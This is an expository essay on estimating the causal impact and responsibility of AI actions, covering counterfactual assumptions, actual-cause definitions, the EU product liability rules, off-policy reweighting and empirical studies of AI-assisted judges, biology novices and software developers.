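Suppose treatments C and E each save half of all patients. Perhaps the same patients would survive on either treatment, or perhaps everyone who dies on C would survive on E. Hospital records would look the same in both cases. For a patient who died on C, switching to E would have raised the chance of survival by zero in the first case and by 100 percentage points in the second.

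Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity to get a single answer. This means that each variable's possible values have a fixed order, and a higher random number never gives a value lower in that order, whatever came before. If the order runs from death to survival, the same patients must survive on C and on E, so the effect of switching is zero.

The classical sampler for tokens, which lays them end to end on a line, is one such model. Their order matters when there are three or more values. In the earlier example, if "ask" came before "refund" on the line, the agent would have switched from "refund" to "ask" one time in three. If "refund" came first, the agent would certainly have drawn "refund" again.

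Triantafyllou and colleagues used a game with six simulated agents, where they knew the true model, to measure the errors caused by assuming the wrong order. These errors could be large, but they were relatively small when the assumed order was the reverse of the correct one. This is to be expected, since reversing the order doesn't change which values overlap. In the sepsis simulator, where they did not know the true model, they tried five other random orders and saw similar patterns.

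They also assume that the random terms are independent of one another. Suppose a clinician overrides the AI because a patient's skin has turned grey, which nobody records. Such patients are more likely to die whatever the treatment, so an analyst who works only from the recorded condition would wrongly conclude that overriding was harmful. Trying different orders wouldn't reveal this mistake.

Randomised experiments would not remove the need for such assumptions. When the outcome comes more than one step after the action, even the average agent-specific effect cannot in general be calculated from experimental data alone. The average total effect of a recommendation is much easier to measure.

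### A judge with and without a risk score

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. When someone is arrested there, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release them without a deposit. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime, and a further rule turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers calculated the recommendation for all 1,891 cases in their analysis and showed it to the judge in a randomly chosen half.

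The researchers recorded the recommendation, whether the judge saw it, and the judge's decision as separate variables. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often the judge required cash bail.

| PSA recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Release without a deposit | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
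| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

Seeing a recommendation made the judge somewhat more likely to follow it, whether it was for or against cash bail, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed. An analyst who treated "the PSA recommended cash bail" as the same action as "the judge required cash bail" would be wrong about nearly half of the people for whom the judge saw a cash bail recommendation.

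The experiment compares showing the judge a recommendation with showing none. It can't show what the judge would have done if the PSA had recommended release instead of bail, because the researchers never changed the recommendation itself.

Testing whether the PSA improved decisions requires dealing with missing outcomes. Bail counts as unnecessary if the person would not have been arrested again after release without a deposit, but nobody can observe this for someone who had to post bail. Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number N in each would not be arrested again if released. If the judge releases 600 of these N people without the score and 620 with it, unnecessary bail falls from N − 600 to N − 620, a difference of 20 whatever N is.

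In the version of the study published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in unnecessary bail, in releases followed by a new arrest, or in the two combined. They also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone. The experiment had no group in which it did, so they could only calculate a range for the difference. Even so, the PSA alone would have required unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge. So would Llama 3, a language model given the same information.

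These results come from interim data on about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. The method assumes that the person arrested did not know whether the judge had seen the score, and that seeing the score in one case did not affect the judge's other decisions. It also takes into account only what people would do if released without a deposit, so it counts bail as the correct decision even for someone who would be arrested again after posting it.

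Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on such tools and concludes that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One reason for the small effect in Dane County may be that, when the PSA's recommendation was hidden, the judge still made the decision it would have recommended in about 70% of cases.

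## Outcomes with more than one sufficient cause

A recommendation changes nothing if the judge would have made the same decision without it. Similarly, an AI system that kills people makes no difference to whether they survive if something else was about to kill them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a military drone near two neighbouring camps. Refugees live in one, and rebels in the other are preparing an attack that will kill every refugee. The drone's software considers only the refugees' interests but cannot tell which camp is which, and it bombs the refugees' camp.

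Suppose 200 refugees lived there. All 200 died in the bombing, and all 200 would have died in the rebels' attack, so the effect of the bombing on the number of deaths is

200 − 200 = 0

The but-for test counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. On this test, the drone did not cause the deaths. Neither did the rebels, because the refugees would have died without them too. Philosophers call this kind of case preemption, because one cause produced the outcome before a backup could. They call it overdetermination when several sufficient causes all operate.

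The shop could face a milder version. Suppose its agent pays a false claim at 3 p.m., and a backup program pays every claim still open at midnight. By the next morning, the shop has lost $400 with or without the agent's refund, so the refund's effect is zero. That figure is useful to an owner deciding whether to switch off the agent and keep the backup. But an auditor who tested switching off each program while the other stayed on would conclude that neither was costing the shop anything, although switching off both would save $400.

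The impact of zero also depends on the alternative. Compared with holding fire, the bombing made no difference to the number of refugees who died. But if the drone had bombed the other camp and destroyed the rebels' forces, the refugees would have lived, so compared with that alternative the bombing resulted in 200 more refugee deaths.

### Describing the outcome more finely

One way to avoid a counterfactual impact of zero is to describe the outcome in more detail. Suppose the bombs fell at noon and the rebels would have attacked at 1 p.m. The refugees would have died that day in any case, but without the drone they would not have died at noon. Beckers and colleagues mention that a causal model can include this detail with separate variables for whether someone is alive at different times. If the model has a variable for whether the refugees are alive at 12:30, the bombing passes the but-for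 test.

Lewis objected that this makes trivial influences count as causes. The doctor who delayed a patient's death by four minutes would count as a cause of that death. Similarly, if a headwind delayed the drone by a second, the refugees would not have died at exactly that moment without the wind, so the wind would count as a cause of their deaths.

The objection is strong against listing causes but weaker against measuring the size of an effect, because a minor factor then counts as having only a minor effect. The wind lengthened each refugee's life by one second, while the drone shortened each life by an hour, or 200 hours in total. In the shop, the agent's refund went out nine hours before the backup would have paid. At 5% interest, having the $400 for those nine hours is worth about two cents.

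These figures are correct, but few people would accept "200 hours of life" as a full account of what the drone did. Other details of the outcome can't be quantified. Without the drone, the refugees would have died from gunfire instead of bombs. The drone was therefore a cause of their dying by bombs, but that doesn't show how much worse off they were. An analyst who can add details to the description of the outcome after the event can make almost any action pass the but-for test, so that description, like the description of the alternative, needs to be fixed in advance.

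### Holding part of the situation fixed

Most people would say that the drone killed the refugees because its bombs reached them and the rebels' attack did not. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, makes this idea precise with a structural causal model. In his version, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
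2. There is some set of other variables such that, if the analyst holds them at their actual values and changes the event, the outcome no longer happens.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

The third condition excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. If the set in the second condition is empty, the second condition becomes the but-for test.

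Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a story in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. Their equations fit the drone too. Let D be 1 if the drone bombs the camp and R be 1 if the rebels are ready to attack. Then

B = D, where B is 1 if the bombs kill the refugees

A = 1 if R = 1 and B = 0, and otherwise 0, where A is 1 if the rebels' attack kills them

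K = 1 if B = 1 or A = 1, and otherwise 0, where K is 1 if the refugees die

In the actual case, D, R, B and K are all 1, and A is 0. The bombing and the deaths both happened, so the first condition holds. To test the second condition, the analyst holds A at its actual value of 0 and changes D to 0. B and K then become 0, so the refugees live, and the second condition holds. The third condition holds because D is a single variable with no smaller parts. The bombing is therefore an actual cause of the deaths.

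The rebels' readiness fails the second condition. Changing R to 0 does not affect B, and the analyst may hold B only at its actual value of 1. The refugees die whatever else the analyst holds fixed, so R is not a cause.

This result depends on having A and B in the model. Suppose the analyst leaves them out and writes only that the refugees die if the drone bombs or the rebels are ready. With R held at 1, changing D no longer saves anyone. The bombing and the rebels' readiness are now a cause only together, and each is just part of that cause. An investigator therefore needs to know which process reached the victims. In the shop example, the investigator would check the log to see whether the backup program paid anything, as well as whether it was ready to.

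Earlier versions of the definition, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, gave the analyst more freedom. In one of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. The 2001 version lets the analyst suppose that Billy never threw, although he did. Mark Hopkins and Pearl then published an example in which the 2001 version arguably gave the wrong answer, and Halpern and Pearl tightened the rules in 2005. Other researchers found counterexamples to the tightened rules. The 2015 version lets the analyst hold variables fixed only at the values they actually had. All three versions count any single event that passes the but-for test as a cause. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of causation is the right one, and tries only to show that his is useful.

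Holding a variable at its actual value can also produce a situation that makes little sense. In the drone calculation, the drone holds fire and the rebels are ready, yet their attack kills nobody. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern notice the same oddity in the rock example, where Billy throws and misses although the story says his aim is perfect. Such a situation seems acceptable in a test for which of two processes killed the refugees, but it cannot serve as the baseline for an impact estimate because it doesn't describe what would have happened. A report on the drone could say both that the bombing killed 200 people and that, compared with holding fire, it left the number of deaths unchanged.

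A different complaint is that such definitions count too many things as causes. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) describes a machine that pushes a block from position 50 to position 52 while an obstacle stands far behind it, at position 20. Under these definitions, the obstacle's position is a cause of the block's movement because someone could have put the obstacle in front of the block. Similarly, the Queen of England is a cause of some flowers withering because she could have watered them. In the refund case, everyone with the power to switch off the agent would be a cause of the loss.

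Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, handles such cases by adding a theory of what normally happens, so that unusual alternatives count for less. Chuck and colleagues object that nobody can write down how normal every situation is in a large environment. Their method instead learns from data which variables matter in situations like the actual one. It excludes the obstacle because the block would have moved just as far with the obstacle almost anywhere else. Naming the alternative would also help, since nobody had in mind the comparison "at position 20 rather than directly in front of the block".

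### A necessary part of a sufficient set

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which does not require imagining a failed attack. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without that condition.

"The drone bombed the camp" and "the refugees were in the camp" were together enough for the deaths. The second condition would not have been enough without the bombing, so the bombing is a cause. The rebels' readiness could lead to the deaths only if nobody else killed the refugees first. That condition did not hold, so the readiness belongs to no sufficient set of this kind. As with Halpern's definition, the analyst must list the steps between each possible cause and the deaths to reach this answer. Halpern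 shows that a definition based on Wright's test agrees with an earlier Halpern-Pearl definition under certain conditions, which hold in all the examples he and Pearl had considered.

Liu and Belle (2025), in *What Is a Counterfactual Cause in Action Theories?*, show how a test that ignores those steps can go wrong. They work with a record of actions, much like an agent's log. They test part of the record by removing it, along with any later actions that are no longer possible, and checking whether the outcome still occurs. In one example, a robot picks up object C and then object D, and the outcome is that it holds at least one of them. If the first action is removed, the outcome still occurs because the robot picks up D. The test therefore identifies both actions together as the cause, although the outcome had already occurred after the first. Liu and Belle acknowledge that their test handles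 preemption badly because it disregards the order of competing actions.

An engineer who deleted one refund call from a log containing two would have the same problem. If the outcome is "the customer received at least one refund", deleting either call alone doesn't change it. If the outcome is the amount paid, deleting either call reduces it by $400.

### When 700 take part and 100 are enough

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. For illustration, suppose that an attack with 700 participants needs only 100, that any 100 would do, and that it costs the victim $700,000. The table shows the effect of removing some of the agents.

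| Agents removed | Agents left | Loss prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 699 | $0 |
| 600 | 100 | $0 |
| 601 | 99 | $700,000 |
| 700 | 0 | $700,000 |

Each of the 700 agents has an effect of zero, so an assessor who examined them one at a time and added up their effects would find no damage, but the effect of the whole group is $700,000. If only 100 agents had taken part, the same method would overstate the damage. Each agent would have been necessary, so each would have an effect of $700,000, and the total would be $70 million.

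To find the group's effect, the assessor has to remove the whole group from the counterfactual. This is easy to justify if all the agents run the same model and the question is about that model, because a decision not to run it would have removed them all. It is harder to justify if 700 unconnected users each started one agent, because no single decision would have stopped them all.

The NESS test counts each of the 700 agents as a cause, because any agent together with 99 others is enough for the attack, and the 99 alone are not. On Halpern's 2015 definition, no single agent is a cause, but any group of 601 is. Removing 601 agents would leave only 99, which is too few, whereas removing 600 would leave 100, which is enough. Each agent is therefore part of a cause.

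The NESS test would give the same answer for any number of agents from 100 upwards. Halpern's definition makes each agent a cause by itself if exactly 100 take part, but only part of a cause whether there are 101 or 700. Chockler and Halpern propose a measure that separates all these cases, called the degree of responsibility. For any cause, it is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. It is zero for anything that is not a cause. They use the earlier Halpern-Pearl definition, which allows such changes. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six has a degree of 1.

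In the attack, 600 other agents would have to stay out before one agent's participation mattered. Its degree of responsibility is therefore 1/601, or about 0.17%. The next table compares the measures, including the Shapley value. Here the Shapley value divides the loss equally because the agents are interchangeable.

| Measure | 700 agents take part | 100 agents take part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of one agent | $0 | $700,000 |
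| Effect of the whole group | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Degree of responsibility of each agent | 1/601 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each agent | $1,000 | $7,000 |

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they are not shares. They total about 1.16 with 700 agents and 100 with 100 agents. In the 700-agent case, a court that charged each agent's owner 1/601 of the loss would collect about $815,000 for damage of $700,000. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) makes the related point that the degree does not behave like a probability. The measure is better for comparing participants, and *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that it qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

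These results depend heavily on whether the agents are interchangeable. If the attack also needed a coordinator that no other agent could replace, the coordinator would have a degree of responsibility of 1 and an effect of $700,000, however many agents followed its instructions.

The degree of responsibility can also depend on details of the model. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1/2 for breaking the bottle, because one thing, Billy's throw, would have to change before the outcome depended on hers. The drone would also get 1/2, because the rebels would have to stand down before the outcome depended on the drone. But if the analyst may hold the rebels' attack at its actual value, in which it killed nobody, nothing has to change and the drone's degree is 1. The 2014 paper accepts that Suzy's degree depends on which settings the model allows. Anyone who reports a degree for an AI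 system should say which settings they allowed.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that one would expect given what the participant knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of the marksmen knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have zero, while all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose that, from the information available to an agent joining the attack, it was equally likely that 100 or 700 agents would take part. Its degree of blame would be

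0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/601 ≈ 0.50

even if 700 did take part and its responsibility was only 1/601. Chockler and Halpern add that what someone should have known may matter more than what they knew. They also warn that neither measure covers moral responsibility, because both leave out intentions and the other actions that were available.

### How courts choose the alternative

In negligence cases, courts apply the but-for test by replacing only the wrongful aspect of what the defendant did. Suppose a driver going 50 miles an hour in a 30 zone hits a pedestrian. The court asks what would have happened if he had driven at a lawful speed, not if he had stayed at home, because driving itself was not wrongful. If he would have hit the pedestrian just as hard at 30, his speeding was not a but-for cause of the injury.

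Under the same rule, a court would have to decide what was wrong with the shop's refund before working out its effect. If the fault was paying without waiting for the delivery record, the alternative is to wait. The agent would then have refused the refund, and the shop would have saved $400. If the only fault was an unclear closing message, the alternative is the same refund with a clearer message, and the effect on the payment is zero.

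Product liability depends on a defect rather than an action. An example from Beckers and colleagues shows the difference. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead, which it will hit within 8 seconds. The system allows drivers 10 seconds to take control, so alerting Bob, the driver, seems pointless. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more severely, but Bob claims he could have steered round it unhurt if his car had alerted him. Beckers and colleagues score his outcome as 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car.

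| Alternative to steering into the fence | Bob's outcome | Effect of steering into the fence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing and hit the other car | 0 | +0.5 |
| Alert Bob, if his claim is true | 1 | −0.5 |

On their definition, the car harmed Bob even if it had only the first alternative. If we hold fixed that the collision did not happen, Bob would have been unhurt had the car not steered. But they do not call this strict harm, because doing nothing would actually have been worse for him. If the car could have alerted Bob and his claim is true, it strictly harmed him. They aim only to show exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, not to settle which model is right.

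In a product liability claim, Bob could argue that the missing alert was a defect. The comparison would then be between this car and the same car with an alert. He would not have to show that steering into the fence was the wrong choice for the car he had, and it may well have been the best one.

### The EU's presumptions about defects

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the EU's product liability rules and expressly includes software. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. It is not defective merely because a better product exists or an update comes out later, so Bob couldn't win just by showing that next year's model has an alert. The shop couldn't use the Directive to recover its $400, because only natural persons can claim. They can claim only for death, injury, or loss of property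 or data, excluding some property and data used professionally.

A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 helps with presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal or foreseeable use.
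- The court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.
- If proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes whichever the claimant could not prove.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If Bob established that the missing alert was a defect and that his injury was typical of that defect, the manufacturer would have to show that the alert would not have helped, perhaps with data on how few drivers can react within 8 seconds. The presumption changes who has to supply evidence about the alternative without changing the alternative itself.

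The Directive does not define a causal link, so it does not settle what happens when a backup cause would have done the same damage. A third party's act that also caused the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them. These rules mean an injured person does not have to divide the harm between a model's developer and the company that built the product, but they apply only once a defect has counted as a cause.

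Judges were already relaxing proof requirements before the revision. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2015, the court held that pacemakers from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. In 2017, it allowed national courts to rely on presumptions about defect and causation in vaccine cases, even without scientific consensus. The first ruling could matter for AI products because thousands of customers may use the same version of a model. However, a high failure rate would still not show that the model's failure caused a particular injury.

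National law still governs claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new product rules into national law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Twelve others had started, and the remaining thirteen, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany is not listed as finished, although it published its new Act on 27 October, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), but the responsible department said it would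 meet the deadline.

National versions also differ, even though the Directive is supposed to produce the same rules everywhere. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", so a claimant there need only show that proof is difficult. The German Act lets courts order third parties, such as software suppliers, to disclose evidence, which could help a claimant whose case depends on model logs the defendant does not hold.

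The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. The 1985 rules still cover older products. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update after the changeover may bring an older product under the new rules. If a developer updates its model every few weeks, a claimant may therefore have to establish which version caused the damage to determine which rules apply.

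## Measuring the effect of a whole deployment

Suppose the shop's owner wants to know how much it would cost or save to replace the model in its agent with a newer one. The action is now the replacement, rather than any single refund. The alternative is to keep the old model, and the outcome is the average amount the shop pays on a claim. The shop could try the new model on half of its customers for a month, but under some conditions it can estimate the effect from its existing log of past claims.

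### Reweighting an old log

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, developed a method of this kind for the advertising system of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They wanted to know how many clicks the system would have received if it had scored ads differently. To find out, they count a logged case more heavily if the new system would have been more likely than the old one to do the same thing, and less heavily if it would have been less likely. Write x for the circumstances of a case, a for the logged action and y for the outcome. The estimate for the new system is the average over all cases of

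y × P_new(a | x) / P_old(a | x)

The ratio is called the weight. The analyst doesn't need to know how people respond to each action, because the logged outcomes already include their responses.

Take four false claims that reached the shop while the delivery record was missing. When the record is missing, the old model refunds half of all claims, and the new model would refund a quarter. Both refuse the rest without giving reasons.

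| Logged action | Paid after thirty days | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | $400 | 50% | 25% | 0.5 | $200 |
| Refund | $400 | 50% | 25% | 0.5 | $200 |
| Refusal, but a clerk paid later | $400 | 50% | 75% | 1.5 | $600 |
| Refusal, and no clerk paid | $0 | 50% | 75% | 1.5 | $0 |

The shop actually paid an average of $300 on these claims. The weighted payments add up to $1,000, so the estimate for the new model is $250 a claim, a saving of $50. Four claims are far too few for a reliable estimate. In the long run, clerks pay one false claim in four, rather than one in two as in this sample, so a long log would give about $250 a claim for the old model and $175 for the new one.

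The method works only if the old system sometimes did what the new one would do. In the refund equations, the agent refunds every claim when the record is missing. Its log therefore contains no refusals of such claims, so weighting the log cannot be used to estimate what they would have cost. For this reason, Bottou and colleagues added randomness. An ad needs a minimum score to appear above Bing's search results, and they multiplied this minimum by a random number for each page, on 22 million pages over five weeks. Their estimates of what lower minimums would have done closely matched what happened on a separate set of pages where the minimums really were about 18% lower. The added randomness slightly increased the number of ads above the search results but made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

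Actions that were rare under the old system also make the estimate unreliable. If the old model refused 1% of the time and the new one would refuse 50%, each logged refusal has a weight of 50, and a few of them can determine the estimate. Bottou and colleagues drop the cases with the largest weights and calculate how much leaving them out could change the estimate.

We can do the same for a new model that always gives reasons when it refuses, which the old model never did. The two refusals in the table now have a weight of zero, since the new model would never refuse without giving reasons. The four weights average 0.25 instead of 1, a sign that the log covers only a quarter of what the new model would do. That quarter contributes $100 to the average payment. The other three quarters could cost from $0 to $400 a claim, which adds at most $300, so the new model's average is between $100 and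 $400. The true average is $100, because customers who get reasons don't pursue their claims, but the shop can't learn this from the old log.

Long runs make the problem worse because the weights of successive steps multiply. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten logged steps, the run has a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

### Which variable counts as the action

The shop could calculate its weights from the exact text of each message or from the decision to refund or refuse. Suppose the old model has two ways of wording a refund and uses each for 25% of claims, while the new model would use one for 5% and the other for 20%. A logged refund then has a weight of 0.2 or 0.8 if the shop goes by the text, and 0.5 if it goes by the decision. The estimate from the table would be $250 by decision, but $190, $250 or $310 by text, depending on how the two refunds were worded.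 The customer gets $400 whichever wording the model uses, so the variation between wordings is only noise.

Bottou and colleagues made a similar change to their own estimates. They had altered the scoring of ads, but users see the ads, not the scores, and many different scores lead to the same page. They therefore compared how likely each version of the system was to show the same ads in the same positions, rather than to produce the same scores. The estimates became more precise and covered a wider range of possible changes to the minimum score.

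Weighting by a variable nearer the outcome is safe only if every path from the change to the outcome passes through that variable. The ads on the page are enough for counting clicks, but to estimate revenue Bottou and colleagues also had to include the prices of the clicked ads, because the scores affect what an advertiser pays for a click. The shop would have the same problem if it weighted by "refused" and one model gave reasons more often than the other.

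### Reactions that the log cannot contain

Bottou and colleagues ask how Bing would have performed after a change "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They treat every page as a separate trial that does not affect later pages, and call this the isolation assumption. They admit that the assumption is only partly true, because a search engine that shows too many irrelevant ads may get more clicks today, but its users can learn to ignore the ads or move to a competitor.

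The shop's customers could also react. If they learned that the new model rarely pays claims without a delivery record, fewer people might send false claims, and some honest customers might shop elsewhere. The log contains only claims from people who were used to the old model.

The successful check at Bing was designed to match the isolation assumption, so it did not test that assumption. The researchers randomly assigned a version to each page, regardless of who was looking at it, so one person could see several versions and had little chance to adapt to any of them. The check is good evidence that reweighting can measure an immediate effect. To measure slower effects, an experimenter would have to give each user one version and wait, typically for a couple of months. Bottou and colleagues think it is probably impossible to control for users and advertisers at the same time, because several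 advertisers compete in each auction. They suggest also tracking measures such as how relevant human judges find the ads, which can give warning that users are becoming dissatisfied.

### Novices with and without language models

When the action is giving people access to AI, researchers can randomise who gets access. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) who had only the internet.

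The trial measured the effect of having access to the models, which differs from the effect of using them. Some participants barely used the models, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens. "Access" also covered any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the result can't be attributed to one company's product. The researchers used versions without the safety classifiers that screen dangerous requests, which makes the result less representative of the effect of a public release.

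The models may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The success rate with the models could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without them.

Other outcomes in the same trial favour the models. In one of the core tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled the tasks, which estimated the group's success rate on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the internet group, though the data were also consistent with no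 effect. The trial therefore shows a slight disadvantage for the language-model group if only completion of the core tasks is reported, but a fairly consistent advantage if only the intermediate steps are.

The models also changed during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The action was therefore access to the models three companies offered that summer, mostly ones that existed in June. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that advanced models could do.

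### A company that doubled its pull requests

Most companies don't assign AI at random. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

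That figure compares the company with its own past, so it includes the effect of anything else that changed, such as pressure from the target. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. If everyone responded to the target by splitting their work into 10% more pull requests, the increase would cancel out. By their preferred estimate, AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026.

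The 1.46 estimate is also uncertain. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Most of the estimated gain comes from output rising as developers accumulated AI-written code, but productive developers accumulate more of it anyway. Other statistical methods gave average effects after adoption of about 14% to 42%, and one of the lower estimates was not statistically significant.

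Another difficulty is that one developer's AI use can affect another's output, which is called a spillover. Pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Suppose developers with AI go from 10 pull requests a month to 14, while colleagues without it fall from 10 to 9 because they spend more time reviewing. Comparing the two groups would put the effect of AI at 5 pull requests a month, although it raised its users' output by only 4. If the groups were equally large, the company would gain an average of 1.5 pull requests a month per developer.

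Spillovers can also make the estimate too low. If the colleagues rose to 11 because they borrowed tools that others had built with AI, the comparison would give 3 instead of 4. Random assignment would not solve this if the two groups still reviewed each other's code. Researchers would have to randomise whole teams or companies that have little to do with each other.

The company also absorbed the extra work with less human review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review spread to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues point out that such measures miss many defects. An assessor who looked only at the company's target would have missed the change in reviewing.

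### Lines of code, releases and users

A pull request is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code, from the first lines of code to published releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

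| Outcome | Increase |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

"AI raised developers' output by 180%" and "AI raised developers' output by 30%" are both fair summaries of this table. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that each stage still needs, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. In their model, if one stage grows by a factor A and the human work at the next stage stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

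(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. Applying the formula five times gives growth factors of 1.55 for files, 1.30 for commits, 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for projects and 1.09 for releases. The measured factor for releases was 1.10, but the researchers chose the constants to fit these figures, so this is not an independent test. However large A becomes, the next stage can grow by at most 59%.

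Releasing more apps doesn't necessarily increase how much people use them. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. They found that new apps became more common in most of them, but total usage did not increase. They measured usage by downloads or numbers of ratings in the first three months after launch. This part of the study has no comparison group, so it can't show what usage would have been without AI. It does suggest that many new apps attracted few users or took users from other new apps. In the second case, an app could succeed for its developer without adding to total usage.

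The 180% figure also needs care because it adds separate estimates for the three kinds of tool (36%, 109% and 34%), and the developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 were a different sample from those who adopted agents in 2025. People may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, which would inflate the estimates. As a check, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, but it gives an idea of how large the bias could be.

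The 180% is also an average of individual percentages, which differs from the percentage change in total output. Demirer and colleagues imagine one developer who goes from 1 commit to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise from 101 to 112, or 11%. (The paper gives 5%, apparently because it divides the average change by the total.) The distinction matters here because the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. With agents that work alongside them, the least active quarter made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more.

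### Tools that improve during the study

Both studies of programmers cover a period in which the models improved several times. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of three new Claude models from that of growing use but couldn't. When they pretended that a model had come out in August 2025, a month without a release, the invented release seemed to matter as much as the real ones.

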